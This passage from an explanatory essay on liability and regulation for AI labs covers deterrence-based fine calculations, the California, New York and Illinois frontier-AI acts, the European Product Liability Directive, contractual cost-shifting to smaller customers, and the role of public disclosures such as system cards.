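Suppose a lab's carelessness does $100 million of damage and the lab has a 25% chance of being caught. The total penalty should then be $400 million, so that the expected penalty equals the damage. If the victims were the lab's customers and the lab would lose $300 million of business, a $100 million fine is enough. If the victims were strangers and the lab would lose no business, the fine has to be the full $400 million.

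American penalties are far smaller. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, to bring them closer to California's. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A European fine of 3% of its 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. The state penalties apply to failing to publish, report or follow a framework, not to the harm itself, for which victims may have separate claims.

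Raising fines indefinitely wouldn't work either. If the chance of being caught were 3.5%, the low estimate for financial misreporting in the United States, the fine under the formula would be nearly $2.9 billion, and a smaller lab would go bankrupt long before paying it. At a 50% chance, the fine would be $200 million. Better detection therefore matters a great deal, and it depends partly on labs admitting to incidents. A large fine for concealing an incident encourages labs to report it, but they may report less if every incident they report also brings a large fine.

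### Costs, contracts and delay

Industry groups opposed SB 53 from the start. An analysis by the California State Assembly listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of the bill and Anthropic as a supporter. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. The California, Illinois and New York Acts share most of their definitions, so the differences are fairly small so far, but they could grow. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) notes that a new office in New York's financial regulator can write further rules.

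Small intermediaries have little to fear from these Acts, but product liability is a more serious worry because a ten-person company can owe damages for a flaw it had no way of finding. Reed and colleagues observe that the companies adapting a model are often smaller and less technically capable than the lab, though they customise it for the settings where harm occurs. They argue against putting the whole burden on any one company. Microsoft, which sells other labs' models, helped fund their work, but the argument is sound. Blycha and colleagues add that strict liability could discourage companies from using AI agents at all if they can't manage the risk or insure against it.

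Labs can also use contracts to pass the cost on to their customers. The European Directive stops a company from contracting out of its liability to victims, but a lab can still require its customers to reimburse it. If a court awarded the woman €500,000 and the lab paid, it could demand that sum from the cleaning company. If the company had only €60,000, the lab would lose the other €440,000. That risk gives the lab a reason to check what its smaller customers are building, or at least whether they have insurance. It could recover the full sum from a large, solvent customer, so the law would put little financial pressure on it in that case.

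Much of this law is too new to have changed anything. New York's Act hasn't taken effect, the first Illinois audits are more than a year away, and the European Directive won't help people harmed by products that were already on the market. California moved quickly by legal standards, suing less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but labs can release several new models while a case is in court.

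Few shoppers will ever read a lab's safety framework, but that matters less if software suppliers and journalists do. Outsiders noticed, for example, that GPT-4.1 had no system card. Illinois will require large labs to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so a supplier or a watchdog could compare several labs automatically. But the summaries will cover catastrophic risk, so a supplier will still have to find out for itself whether a shoe shop's chatbot gets the returns policy right.
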